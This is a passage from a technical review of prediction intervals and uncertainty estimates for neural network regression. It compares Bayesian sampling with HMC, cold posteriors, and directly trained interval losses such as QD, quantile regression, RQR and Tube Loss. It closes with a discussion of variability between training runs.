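They also tested a small network with 50 hidden units on five standard regression datasets, using one chain of 90 samples for each. HMC usually matched or beat the other methods in typical error and log-likelihood. They did not report interval coverage, and the better log-likelihoods may partly reflect the smaller errors.

Most of the other results concern classification, where calibration means how closely confidence matches accuracy. HMC was better calibrated than a single trained network, which was very overconfident. On CIFAR-10, HMC, SGLD, ensembles and mean-field inference all tended to be slightly underconfident. Ensembles and mean-field inference were the best calibrated, even though HMC approximates the posterior more faithfully.

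The table gives each method's accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. It also shows how far each method's predicted probabilities were from HMC's. A distance of 0.1 means that, on average, a tenth of the probability would have to move to a different class for the two predictions to match. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Distance from HMC, ordinary | Distance from HMC, corrupted |
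|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 | 0.214 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.099 | 0.194 |

Ensembles were about as close to HMC as SGLD was, even though only SGLD is meant to sample from the posterior. Mean-field inference was further from HMC. None of the methods that use less compute than HMC matched it as closely as its own chains matched each other. Poor results from SGLD or mean-field inference are therefore not enough to show that the exact posterior would also give poor results.

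The weakness on corrupted images was surprising because people often recommend Bayesian networks for this situation. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that each network sampled by HMC fits the training data less well than an ordinarily trained one, and that averaging the samples makes up for this on familiar images but not on corrupted ones. In a smaller test on handwritten digits with heavy noise, an ordinary network classified nearly 60% of the images correctly, while a single HMC sample classified about 20% correctly. The study does not measure intervals under such shifts, but it shows that accurate sampling does not guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

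### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion. They compared the posterior with "tempered" versions of it:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ exp(−U(θ) / T)

The ordinary posterior has a temperature T of 1. Lowering T gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated around the best-fitting weights. This is equivalent to copying every observation 1/T times and sharpening the prior to match. On CIFAR-10 and IMDB, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single trained network, and cold posteriors predicted much better. The best temperatures were below 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and between about 0.01 and 0.2 for IMDB.

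If the posterior for f(x) is normal, cooling it to temperature T multiplies its variance by T, so a temperature of 0.1 makes the credible interval for the function 32% as wide but leaves the observation noise unchanged. For the machine with a model standard deviation of 3 days and a noise standard deviation of 4 days, the 95% prediction interval shrinks from ±9.8 to ±8.1 days. If the original uncertainty was correct, coverage falls to 89%. At an input with few data nearby, where the model's standard deviation might be three times that of the noise, coverage would fall to 61%.

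Many published results for Bayesian networks come from cold posteriors, sometimes unintentionally. Wenzel and colleagues traced a temperature of 1/√n in one sampling paper to a programming mistake and found inadvertent tempering in another. Variational studies often cool the likelihood by multiplying the KL term by a number below 1, and Wenzel and colleagues found values from 1/2 down to 1/100,000. Narrow intervals in such a study may therefore result from the low temperature rather than from the Bayesian posterior itself.

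Izmailov and colleagues found no general need for cooling. On IMDB, a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of those they tried, from 0.03 to 10, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. They attributed most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Using Wenzel's code on CIFAR-10, they found that cooling from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without it. The altered copies carry extra information that the likelihood does not include, so a somewhat colder posterior may be reasonable with augmentation.

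*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone, but also with the prior alone and with curation alone (selecting examples with clear labels). *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the ordinary posterior does not fit the data closely enough. A control experiment by Wenzel and colleagues supports the view that the model is at fault in at least some cases. When they generated data from the prior, HMC and their minibatch sampler agreed closely, and both predicted best at a temperature of 1.

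This evidence comes mainly from classification and concerns posteriors that are too spread out. Regression intervals that are too narrow are the opposite problem, and cooling would narrow them further.

### Accurate predictions with narrow intervals for the signal

Sheinkman and Wade compared HMC (run using NUTS) with mean-field inference on a regression problem with a known true function, sin(10x)x². They used 500 noisy training observations and 100 test points. They varied the width of a single hidden layer from 20 to 2,000 units, and then the depth from one to six layers of 20 units each.

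HMC had smaller errors than mean-field inference at every width, with both ReLU and sigmoid units. But its credible intervals for the function were too narrow, even more so than the mean-field ones. As layers were added, mean-field ReLU networks generally improved in accuracy and coverage, while HMC's ReLU networks got worse. Going from one layer to six also made HMC 15 times slower with ReLUs and more than 30 times slower with sigmoids. When test inputs were outside the range of the training data, HMC's coverage was close to zero.

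These findings concern credible intervals for the true function f(x), so they do not by themselves show that prediction intervals for y were too narrow. Haußmann and colleagues point out that the two kinds of interval need separate validation, because new observations can test a prediction interval directly but the true function is normally unknown. Sheinkman and Wade knew the true function, but their coverage formula, as printed, counts values of y for both kinds of interval. If those values were noisy observations, even perfect credible intervals would contain too few of them because they leave out the noise, and any method with wider intervals would appear better calibrated.

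Sheinkman and Wade suggest that poor mixing may have caused the narrow intervals, but they don't report R-hat or effective sample sizes. They also ran HMC on the 20-unit ReLU network from ten random starts. Combining the ten runs barely improved coverage in either of two tests that went beyond the training inputs. If the single runs had been stuck in different regions, combining them should have widened the intervals, though all ten may still have missed the same regions.

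The prior on the noise level is another possible cause. It is a half-normal distribution written with a scale of 0.001, while the true noise is written as N(0, 0.25). If both numbers are standard deviations, the prior is so tight that 500 observations can't overcome it. Even if the true function were given, the most probable noise level would be about 0.07 instead of 0.25. The model would then give each observation far too much weight, and even perfect sampling would produce credible intervals about a third of the right width. If both numbers are variances, the most probable noise standard deviation is 0.43 against a true value of 0.5, and the prior does little harm. The experiment therefore cannot establish that HMC's mixing was at fault.

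### Ten simulator functions

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* tested a BNN sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes HMC, on ten functions that stand in for computationally demanding simulations. It compared the BNN with a method that gives the training examples random weights, estimates how the fitted network would change, and tunes the amount of randomness on held-out data.

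The paper describes the BNN's 90% intervals as systematically too narrow, with coverage of around 55%, but its results table shows coverage between 75% and 92.5%, with an average of 86%. The rival method has the same average but varies more, from 70% to 97.5%. Seven of the BNN's ten results are below 90%, most of them only slightly. Every result is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 test points per function and a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Only the 75% result, for a model of water flow through a borehole, is clearly low on its own. Intervals with true 90% coverage would score that low in about one in 200 tests.

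The table supports a modest shortfall, but the 55% figure needs an explanation that the paper does not provide. The paper also omits the network's size, its priors, the number of chains and any convergence diagnostics, so readers cannot tell whether the model, the prior or the sampler caused the shortfall. One clue is that the sampler behaved very differently from function to function, with six runs finishing within 11 seconds and the other four taking about a minute. A prior that suits outputs between 0 and 1 would also be far too restrictive for a function whose values run into the hundreds, unless the outputs were rescaled first.

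### Samplers of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods start each chain from a trained network, so sampling begins at weights that already fit the data well. The microcanonical Langevin ensembles that Sommer and colleagues introduced in 2025 train 12 networks separately and start a chain from each. The sampler keeps the total energy fixed and omits the accept-or-reject test, using small steps to limit the resulting bias. Each chain takes 60,000 steps, including 50,000 for warm-up, so its running time is predictable.

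On six regression datasets, these ensembles had better log-likelihoods than ordinary deep ensembles and slightly better ones than ensembles of NUTS chains. On the largest dataset, sampling took 20 minutes, compared with 153 for NUTS. More accurate predictions explain only part of the gain over deep ensembles. On the yacht data, NUTS and the deep ensemble had nearly the same typical error (0.083 and 0.081), but NUTS had a higher log-likelihood (2.67 compared with 1.62). Sampling must have improved the uncertainty estimates there, although the dataset is very small.

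Sommer and colleagues say their intervals were about as well calibrated as those of the NUTS ensembles. Their R-hat values, calculated by splitting each chain into four parts, were lower than those of NUTS but still well above 1.1. The chains had therefore not converged by the usual standard, even though their predictions scored well.

These ensembles still compute slopes from the full dataset. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted them to minibatches. They found that minibatch noise can replace the random noise the sampler would otherwise add if it is equally strong in all directions, but biases the samples if it is not. On one ten-dimensional test distribution, the squared bias of the simple version was 0.003 with even noise and 0.50 with correlated noise, compared with 0.19 for SGLD and 0.24 for stochastic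 gradient HMC. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise reduced the 0.50 to 0.06. For a normal distribution centred on zero, a squared bias of 0.19 means that the variance is wrong by about 60%.

*Bayesian Neural Factor Copula Model for Spatial Data* still gives the clearest coverage result for a recent sampled network. Its flexible version, fitted with a stochastic-gradient sampler, came close to 95% coverage. Some of the rival models had intervals of similar width but lower coverage, so the advantage came from making intervals wide in the right places. Despite its theoretical bias, this kind of sampler can evidently give good intervals when the model suits the data.

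### Checks before blaming or trusting the posterior

Low coverage from a sampled BNN may come from the interval calculation, the sampler or the model. Testing them in that order avoids replacing a good model because of a programming error:

1. **Check the calculation.** Confirm that the interval includes observation noise, that the temperature is 1, and that the code scales each minibatch up to the full dataset. Scaling it wrongly has the same effect as counting the data too many or too few times.
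2. **Compare several chains.** Start at least four from different points, and compute R-hat and effective sample size for the noise level and for f(x), including at inputs far from the data. High values of R-hat for individual weights matter much less.
3. **Run the sampler for longer.** If doubling the number of samples widens the intervals, the chains had not finished exploring. For a minibatch sampler, also halve the step size and double the number of steps. Intervals that then become narrower were too wide because of sampling error.
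4. **Fit simulated data.** Draw weights from the prior, use them to generate a dataset of the same size, fit the network, and measure coverage on new simulated observations. Repeat with many draws. The model and prior are now correct by construction, so exact sampling would give 95% coverage on average, and a clear shortfall points to the sampler or the code.
5. **Change the model.** If coverage is right on simulated data but wrong on real data, the noise model and the prior become the main suspects. Plots of held-out errors can test the noise model, and refitting with a wider or narrower prior shows how much the intervals depend on it.

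The simulation test is the most informative of these, but a sampler can pass it and still fail on real data, whose posterior may be harder to explore. The test also takes a lot of computation, since every simulated dataset needs a full sampling run. Using a smaller network makes the test practical, and a sampler that fails there is unlikely to do better on the full-sized network.

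## Training a network to output the bounds

The quality of directly trained intervals depends on the loss and on how well training minimises it. Early losses counted how many observations the intervals contained and penalised wide intervals. A second family of losses adapts quantile regression, which estimates the value that y stays below with a given probability.

### LUBE and the coverage-width criterion

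The 2011 method LUBE uses one network whose two outputs share every hidden layer, so the bounds differ only through the weights of the last layer. Its loss is the coverage-width criterion. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* (Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues, 2019) gives it as

CWC = (MPIW / R) × (1 + γ e^(η(1 − α − PICP)))

R is the range of y, and η is set to 50. The switch γ is 1 if coverage is below the nominal level and 0 otherwise, so the loss equals the normalised width once coverage reaches that level. If coverage is 92% and the nominal level is 95%, the exponential is e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the loss is about 5.5 times the normalised width. The intervals would have to be more than 5.5 times narrower for this shortfall in coverage to reduce the loss.

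The criterion has a serious flaw, because intervals of zero width achieve the best possible loss. They contain no data points, so the factor in brackets rises to about 4 × 10²⁰, but multiplying it by a width of zero gives a loss of zero. Pearce and colleagues found that networks occasionally reached this solution.

Khosravi and colleagues later added the penalty to the width instead of multiplying the two, which removes the false optimum. The loss still jumps by 1 when coverage drops just below the target, the same increase as widening every interval by the whole range of y. Because this jump occurs exactly where training should settle, a further version subtracts 1 from the exponential to make the loss continuous.

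None of these changes removes the weakness, described earlier, of any loss built only from average width and average coverage. Kabir and colleagues describe how a network can reach its target while keeping intervals narrow in critical situations, such as a sudden rise in electricity demand, and missing by a large distance. In the example with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on half the inputs and 1.5 on the other half, correct 95% intervals have a mean width of 3.92. The narrowest intervals with 95% average coverage have a mean width of 3.79, but they cover 98% of observations on the quiet half and only 92% on the noisy half. Even unlimited data would not help, because the loss rewards these narrower intervals.

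### The quality-driven loss

The quality-driven (QD) loss, which Pearce and colleagues published in 2018, keeps the aim of LUBE but derives the coverage penalty from probability theory. If every interval has a 95% chance of containing its observation, and hits are independent, the number of hits c in a batch of n observations follows a binomial distribution. For large n, this is close to a normal distribution with mean n(1 − α) and variance nα(1 − α). Apart from a constant and a factor of ½, its negative log-likelihood is

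(n(1 − α) − c)² / (nα(1 − α)) = n / (α(1 − α)) × (1 − α − PICP)²

For a batch of 100 with 92% coverage and a 95% target, the penalty is 100 / 0.0475 × 0.03², or about 1.9. The same shortfall in a batch of 1,000 gives a penalty of about 19, because it is much stronger evidence that coverage is too low. The exponential term in LUBE does not depend on the number of observations.

Pearce and colleagues apply the penalty only when coverage is too low, multiply it by a weight λ, and add the width:

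QD loss = captured width + λ × n / (α(1 − α)) × max(0, 1 − α − PICP)²

Their usual λ was 15, which raises the penalty from 1.9 to 28. With y scaled to a standard deviation of 1, most of their intervals were between 0.2 and 2.5 wide, so the coverage term dominates the loss until coverage is very close to the target.

Chance makes the coverage penalty dominate even when a network's true coverage is exactly 95%. Such a network still falls short of 95% in 38% of batches of 100, and its penalty averages about 0.55 before weighting. Since the penalty is zero for batches with too much coverage, training in small batches favours intervals that contain somewhat more than 95% of the training data.

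Captured width is the mean width of only those intervals that contain their observation. Pearce and colleagues excluded intervals that miss because these should move or widen, and the loss should not reward shrinking them. But as Morales and Sheppard (2025) describe in *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation*, the intervals may contain no observations at the start of training. Captured width is then zero, its minimum, and training can get stuck.

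The derivation justifies the shape of the penalty, but it doesn't prove that the trained intervals will have the right coverage. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues, 2024) calls the independence and normality assumptions strong and says it is unclear whether the method has any theoretical coverage guarantee.

### Why plain gradient descent fails

The LUBE paper held that gradient descent could not minimise its loss, so it used simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse result. Later groups used genetic algorithms and particle swarms. Pearce and colleagues wanted a loss that standard software could train, and they found what was wrong with LUBE's loss by studying a toy problem with one adjustable weight.

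The problem has ten evenly spaced observations at a single input, x = 1. The lower bound is fixed at 0.15, and the one trainable weight sets the upper bound. The target coverage is 80%, so the best upper bound is 0.9, which puts eight of the ten observations inside the interval.

Gradient descent adjusts the bound according to how the loss would change if the bound moved by a tiny amount. Unless the bound sits exactly on an observation, a tiny move changes the interval's width but not the number of observations inside it. Each gradient step therefore narrows the interval. The bound moves down past 0.9 and keeps going, because the jump in the penalty at each observation never appears in the gradient.

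The remedy is to replace each hit, which is either 0 or 1, with a smooth value:

k = σ(s(y − L)) × σ(s(U − y))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s sets how sharply it rises. With s = 160, the value Pearce and colleagues used throughout, an observation 0.01 inside the upper bound counts as 0.83 of a hit, one exactly on the bound as 0.5, and one 0.01 outside as 0.17. The penalty now has a nonzero slope near each observation, and gradient descent reaches a minimum on the toy problem. The loss uses smooth hits for coverage but still uses exact hits for captured width.

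The smoothing mainly affects observations very close to a bound. An observation 0.1 outside the interval counts as about one ten-millionth of a hit, so it has almost no influence on the bound. This fits the fragility that Pearce and colleagues report. Their networks needed a lower learning rate than mean-variance networks and two to ten times as many passes through the data. Pearce and colleagues did not have to change s between datasets, but Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024), in *Tube Loss*, found that the accuracy of the bounds depended heavily on it.

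### Adding a point prediction

A network trained with the QD loss gives no point prediction, and the interval's midpoint is a poor substitute when the noise is skewed. Three later methods add a point prediction and use it to stabilize training.

QD+, from Salem and colleagues, has a third output for the prediction and adds its squared error to the loss. Another term penalises a prediction that is below the lower bound or above the upper one. If the bounds cross, every possible prediction is at least one of these, so the term also discourages crossing. The loss has three weights to tune instead of one.

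In *PIVEN* (Simhayev, Katz and Rokach, 2020), the third output is a number v between 0 and 1, and the prediction is vU + (1 − v)L, which always lies between the bounds L and U. Simhayev and colleagues argue that training with the QD loss makes a network overfit to the observations already inside their intervals, because only those contribute to captured width. In PIVEN, every observation affects both bounds through the prediction error.

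Morales and Sheppard train two networks. The first learns the point prediction, and the second starts from the first network's weights and learns the bounds. They replace captured width with the average of |U − y| + |y − L|. In their example, the observation is 24 and the bounds are 0.1 and 0.2. Captured width is zero, but the new measure is 47.7, which training can reduce by moving the interval toward the observation.

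The new measure equals the interval's width when the observation falls inside, and the width plus twice the observation's distance from the nearest bound when it falls outside. This is the interval score with α = 1, which is lowest when both bounds are at the median, so the loss needs a second term to keep them apart. That term penalises bounds whose average distance from the observations is less than the largest prediction error in the batch. Its weight changes during training according to whether coverage of the training data is above or below the target. Coverage therefore depends on this adjustment, and minimising the loss does not guarantee it.

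### Learning quantiles instead

The q-quantile of y at input x is the value that y stays below with probability q. A 95% interval can run from the 0.025-quantile to the 0.975-quantile. The pinball loss trains a network to output a quantile u:

q(y − u) if y is above u, and (1 − q)(u − y) if y is below u

For q = 0.975, each unit by which y exceeds u adds 0.975 to the loss, and each unit by which y falls below u adds 0.025. The upward and downward gradients on u cancel when 39 observations lie below it for each one above, so that 97.5% lie below. Unlike a count of hits, this loss changes gradually as the bound moves, so gradient descent works without a smooth approximation.

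Quantile regression for an interval adds the pinball losses of the two bounds. Pouplin and colleagues prove that multiplying this sum by 2/α gives the interval score, so training on the interval score is ordinary quantile regression. For the machine that fails on day 72 when its interval was 50 to 70 days, the pinball loss is 0.025 × 22 = 0.55 for the lower bound and 0.975 × 2 = 1.95 for the upper bound. The total is 2.5, and multiplying it by 2/α = 40 gives 100, the score calculated earlier. Can Wan and colleagues proposed a loss for direct interval forecasts that adds the absolute coverage error to the average interval score, so it also penalizes coverage above the target.

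With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each bound reaches the true quantile at every input, so coverage is correct everywhere and not only on average. In the two-noise example, quantile regression would not make the intervals narrower by covering too few points in the noisy half.

The pinball loss does not prevent the bounds from crossing, so the lower bound can end up above the upper one. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, trained networks to output 19 quantiles at once, from 5% to 95%. On one simulated dataset, some quantiles were in the wrong order for more than 25% of test inputs. Adding a penalty equal to the size of each crossing cut this to less than 3%. A design that builds each quantile by adding a positive amount to the one below made crossing impossible, but its predictions were worse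 on all three simulated datasets. These rates overstate the problem for a network with only two bounds, because neighbouring quantiles 5 percentage points apart cross much more easily than the two ends of a 95% interval.

Natasa Tagasovska and David Lopez-Paz introduced simultaneous quantile regression in 2019. It uses a single network for all nominal levels by making the quantile level q an extra input. Training draws a random q for each example and applies the pinball loss at that level. The trained network can then output any quantile, though quantiles at different levels can still cross.

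This flexibility makes the task harder. Pouplin and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets with a target coverage of 90%. Using the 5% and 95% quantiles gave coverage within 2.5 percentage points of the target on nine datasets, compared with all 12 for ordinary quantile regression. Choosing the narrowest pair of quantiles 90 points apart came that close on only five. The search tends to pick pairs whose estimated distance is too small by chance, so random errors in the quantiles lower the coverage.

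### Relaxed quantile regression

Equal tails are a choice, and for skewed noise they don't give the narrowest interval. Pouplin and colleagues propose relaxed quantile regression (RQR), which fixes the coverage but not the two quantiles. Its loss uses the product of the two errors, κ = (y − L)(y − U), which is negative inside the interval and positive outside:

(1 − α)κ if y is outside, and −ακ if y is inside

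They prove that the minimum of the expected loss has coverage of exactly 1 − α at each input.

The same conditions for a minimum also determine where the interval lies, because they require the observations inside it to have the same average as all observations at that input. When the noise is skewed, the interval must therefore stretch far into the long tail. In a test with skewed noise and 80% intervals, RQR intervals were 1.72 wide, compared with 1.61 for quantile regression, so removing the fixed quantiles did not by itself make the intervals narrower.

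Adding a penalty of λ(U − L)²/2 brought the width down to 1.50. The penalty also lowers coverage by 2λ, so the training target has to rise by the same amount. For a 95% interval, λ cannot exceed 0.025, because the training target would otherwise pass 100%. On the 12 real datasets, the penalised version gave the narrowest or joint narrowest intervals on nine, and quantile regression did so on eight.

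The loss can penalize the correlation between an interval's width and whether it contains its observation, instead of the width itself. This encourages similar coverage for wide and narrow intervals, but it tends to make intervals wider.

The two papers disagree about whether RQR intervals can cross, though both descriptions are accurate. Pouplin and colleagues say they avoid the problem because the loss treats the two outputs alike, so the smaller one becomes the lower bound. Anand and colleagues trained RQR without the width penalty on 3,000 simulated observations plus 60 outliers, and the two outputs crossed. Swapping the labels prevents a negative width, but the interval still shrinks to a single point where the outputs meet, and coverage collapses near that point.

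Outliers have a strong effect because the loss multiplies two errors, one for each bound. If the interval runs from 0 to 1, the product is 2 for an observation at 2 and 90 for one at 10. The product is 45 times larger for the second observation, while its distance to the nearest bound is 9 times larger.

### Tube Loss

Anand and colleagues designed Tube Loss to depend on distances instead of products. It splits each interval at a dividing point m = rU + (1 − r)L, where r is between 0 and 1 and the default of 0.5 puts m in the middle. The loss is

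- (1 − α)(y − U) if y is above the interval;
- α(U − y) if y is inside it and above m;
- α(y − L) if y is inside it and below m;
- (1 − α)(L − y) if y is below the interval.

Observations above the upper bound U pull it outward, and those between m and U pull it inward. For a 95% interval, these pulls balance when one observation lies above U for every 19 between m and U. The lower bound balances in the same way, so 5% of all observations lie outside the interval.

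Anand and colleagues prove that average coverage approaches the nominal level as the data grow, but note that this does not guarantee coverage at each input. A network flexible enough to set its bounds separately at every input would reach the same balance at each one. The formula assumes that U is above L, and they report that the bounds never crossed in their experiments.

Lowering r shifts the whole interval downward, which suits noise with a long upper tail. The dividing point moves down, so fewer observations pull the lower bound inward and more pull the upper bound inward. In a test with such noise and 80% intervals, lowering r from the default of 0.5 to 0.1 made the intervals about 22% narrower. But the default intervals were 6.47 wide, and the true equal-tailed interval for that noise is 5.67 wide, so accurate quantile regression would also have given narrower intervals than the default.

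The theory also has a flaw when r is not 0.5. The loss then jumps at the dividing point, and moving a bound pushes some observations across the jump. The gradient does not include this effect, for the same reason as in the QD toy problem, so gradient descent stops at the balance described above instead of at the true minimum of the loss. With uniform noise, a 90% target and r = 0.1, the interval at the true minimum has only 85% coverage. The coverage result therefore describes where gradient descent stops, and applies to the exact minimum only when r is 0.5.

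The experiments favour Tube Loss less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On each dataset, the win goes to the method with the narrowest intervals among those with at least 90% coverage, and the paper counts nine wins for Tube Loss on the 12 datasets that Pouplin and colleagues used. One of the nine is the yacht data, where its coverage was 89.3%, below the threshold. RQR lost on several datasets where its intervals were similar in width because its coverage was 88% or 89%, a shortfall that would matter little in most uses.

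In a simulation with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, Tube Loss intervals had a reported coverage of 95% and a mean width of 1.78, compared with 98% and 2.17 for the QD loss. The Tube Loss figures can't both hold for new data, because an interval 1.78 wide contains at most 89% of noise that spans 2 units.

Tube Loss also trained about twice as fast as quantile regression in most of the experiments. Quantile regression used two models, one per bound. A single network with two outputs, which Pouplin and colleagues describe as the usual practice, would remove most of that advantage.

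### The same noise under each loss

These losses can give very different intervals with the same coverage. The table shows the 95% interval around f(x) that each loss would give at one input with unlimited data. The noise is the exponential noise used earlier, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a long upper tail.

| Loss | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-driven | −1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
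| Quantile regression | −0.97 | 2.69 | 3.66 |
| RQR, no width penalty | −0.96 | 3.77 | 4.72 |
| Tube Loss, r = 0.5 | −0.95 | 5.04 | 5.99 |
| Tube Loss, r = 0.1 | −0.99 | 2.34 | 3.33 |

All five intervals contain 95% of the noise. The default Tube Loss interval is twice as wide as the shortest one because few observations lie between its midpoint and its upper bound to pull that bound inward. A good choice of r makes it nearly as narrow as the shortest, but the same r applies to all inputs, and the skewness of real noise may vary between them.

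The losses also differ in what they guarantee and how flexible they are:

| Loss | Coverage with unlimited data | Can the outputs cross? | New network for each level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUBE | No guarantee; the original form allows zero width | Yes | Yes |
| Quality-driven | Aims for the right average; no proof | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile regression | Right at every input | Yes | Yes |
| Simultaneous quantile regression | Right at every input and level | Yes | No |
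| RQR | Right at every input, if the target allows for any width penalty | Yes, but relabelling keeps the width from going negative | Yes |
| Tube Loss | Right on average | Not seen in experiments | Yes |

### Coverage is lower on new data

Guarantees that assume unlimited data may not hold for a network trained on a few hundred examples. Pearce and colleagues trained single networks on 200 simulated observations and measured coverage on 2,000 new ones, with a target of 95%. Networks trained by gradient descent with the QD loss had 91% coverage with both normal and exponential noise. A version of LUBE with smooth hits had 90% coverage with normal noise and 91% with exponential noise. Mean-variance networks were also below the target, at 91% and 93% respectively, so the problem isn't specific to direct methods.

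Part of the shortfall would occur even without a network. Suppose there are 20 observations at one input, and the interval has to contain 19 of them. The narrowest interval starts and ends at observations, so it might run from the smallest to the second largest. It covers exactly 95% of the training data, but on average it will contain only 18/21, or 86%, of new observations. With 200 observations, the same calculation gives 94%. A flexible network does worse because it can bend its bounds around individual observations.

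Pouplin and colleagues prove that RQR matches the nominal level on its training data, and then argue that its expected coverage on new data is also exact. The second step wrongly assumes that the bounds are independent of the training data used to determine them. Their result can therefore be relied on only for very large samples.

Quantile regression has the same weakness. In 2021, Yu Bai and colleagues proved that it produces too little coverage even in a simple setting, where the true quantile is a linear function of the inputs and there are more observations than parameters. With d inputs and n observations, a learned quantile at a level q above 0.5 lies above a share of new observations equal to roughly

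q − (q − 0.5) × d/n

The shape of the noise does not matter. With 10 inputs and 200 observations, the upper bound of a 95% interval lies above about 95.1% of new observations instead of 97.5%. The lower bound is off by the same amount, so the interval covers about 90%. The formula does not apply to a network with more weights than observations, but such a network can fit its training data even more closely.

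Trained networks often fall short of the nominal coverage on test data, so a common precaution is to add a small margin to the target coverage during training, as Kabir and colleagues do. The right margin depends on the network and the amount of data, so it has to be chosen using held-out observations.

If coverage on validation data is above the target, Tube Loss can add a penalty of δ|U − L| to narrow the intervals. Anand and colleagues report that this made test intervals 44% narrower on a dataset with 167 observations, while keeping the desired coverage. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 17 observations, so one more observation outside its interval would have lowered coverage by about 6 percentage points.

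### What a single network leaves out

These losses fit the bounds to the spread of y around the training inputs. They don't measure model uncertainty, and nothing in them determines the bounds elsewhere. For example, the QD toy network's upper bound is its one weight times x, so after learning an upper bound of 0.9 at x = 1, it outputs 1.8 at x = 2. Pearce and colleagues remark that there is little basis for this value. A larger network extrapolates in a more complicated way but with no more justification, and it may give a narrow interval far from any data.

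Pearce and colleagues therefore train several networks, as in a deep ensemble, and use the disagreement between their bounds to measure model uncertainty. The final upper bound is

U(ensemble) = mean of the U's + 1.96 × standard deviation of the U's

The lower bound is the mean of the L's minus 1.96 times their standard deviation. PIVEN combines its networks the same way. Pearce and colleagues tested the rule with ten networks and 100 observations of a cubic curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the inputs. The networks disagreed more in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as they should. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say whether the networks disagreed by the right amount.

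Salem and colleagues object that the rule has no theoretical justification, since it treats the two bounds separately, and that it makes intervals too wide. For the machine with a noise standard deviation of 4 days and a model standard deviation of 3 days, each network's interval extends 1.96 × 4 days either side of its own centre, and the rule adds another 1.96 × 3 days. This gives ±13.7 days, with 99.4% coverage, whereas adding the variances gives ±9.8 days.

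Salem and colleagues also found that the code Pearce and colleagues released, unlike their published formula, divides the standard deviation by √m, where m is the number of networks. With five networks, the machine's interval becomes ±10.5 days and has 96% coverage, which is close to the target only by coincidence. Dividing by √m gives the uncertainty in the ensemble's average bound, which shrinks toward zero as m grows. Coverage falls to 91% with 100 networks and to 88% with an unlimited number, the same as leaving out model uncertainty.

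Salem and colleagues instead turn each network's output into a split normal distribution, which joins two halves of normal curves with different widths at the point prediction. They fit it so that the network's bounds fall at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. They then average the distributions and take the final bounds from the mixture. For the machine, this gives about ±9.8 days if the networks' predictions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 days. However, the method assumes a shape for the noise, which direct training was meant to avoid.

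## Measuring how much results change from one training run to the next

Ensembles use the disagreement between networks to estimate model uncertainty, but that disagreement also makes methods hard to compare. A published coverage figure often comes from only one or a few networks, and training again with the same code might give a different figure. To measure this variability, researchers repeat training with a new random seed (the number that starts a program's random-number generator), a new data split or a new training sample.

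### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Bayesian neural network | Direct interval method |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Affect which solution variational inference or dropout reaches; affect HMC only if its chains mix poorly | Affect where the bounds settle, and sometimes whether training works at all |
| Order of the data | Affects every method that uses minibatches, but not full-data HMC | Affects minibatch training; simulated annealing has random moves of its own instead |
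| Training sample | Changes even the exact posterior | Changes the bounds |
| Test split | Changes only the measured coverage | Changes only the measured coverage |
| Monte Carlo draws | Affect both fitting and prediction | None at prediction, because the bounds are the network's outputs |
| Tuning | Prior, noise level, dropout rate, weight of the KL term, step size | Weight of the coverage penalty, sharpness of the smooth hits, coverage margin |

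The exact posterior depends only on the data and the model, so two HMC runs on the same data should give the same intervals. Any difference between them is sampling error, which a longer run can reduce. Networks trained to output intervals directly have no equivalent check, because their losses can have many good minima, and two networks may disagree even though both trained properly.

Variation from Monte Carlo sampling is the easiest to reduce, because drawing more networks requires no retraining. A standard deviation estimated from 50 sampled networks has a standard error of about 10%. If model uncertainty makes up nearly all of a 95% interval, an error of that size shifts coverage by about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 draws, the shift is about half a point. These errors don't average out over the test set if the same sampled networks are used for every input.

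Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured most of these sources of variation separately on five tasks, mainly classification, varying each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the data. They also ran 20 independent tuning searches of 200 trials each, and the choice of settings added about as much variance as the initial weights. None of the tasks involved prediction intervals, so the proportions may differ for coverage. But the usual practice of repeating training with new initial weights could easily miss the largest source of variation.

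Fixing every seed doesn't guarantee identical results. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different graphics processors and software versions. For one of the five tasks, they could not get fully reproducible results even on the same hardware.

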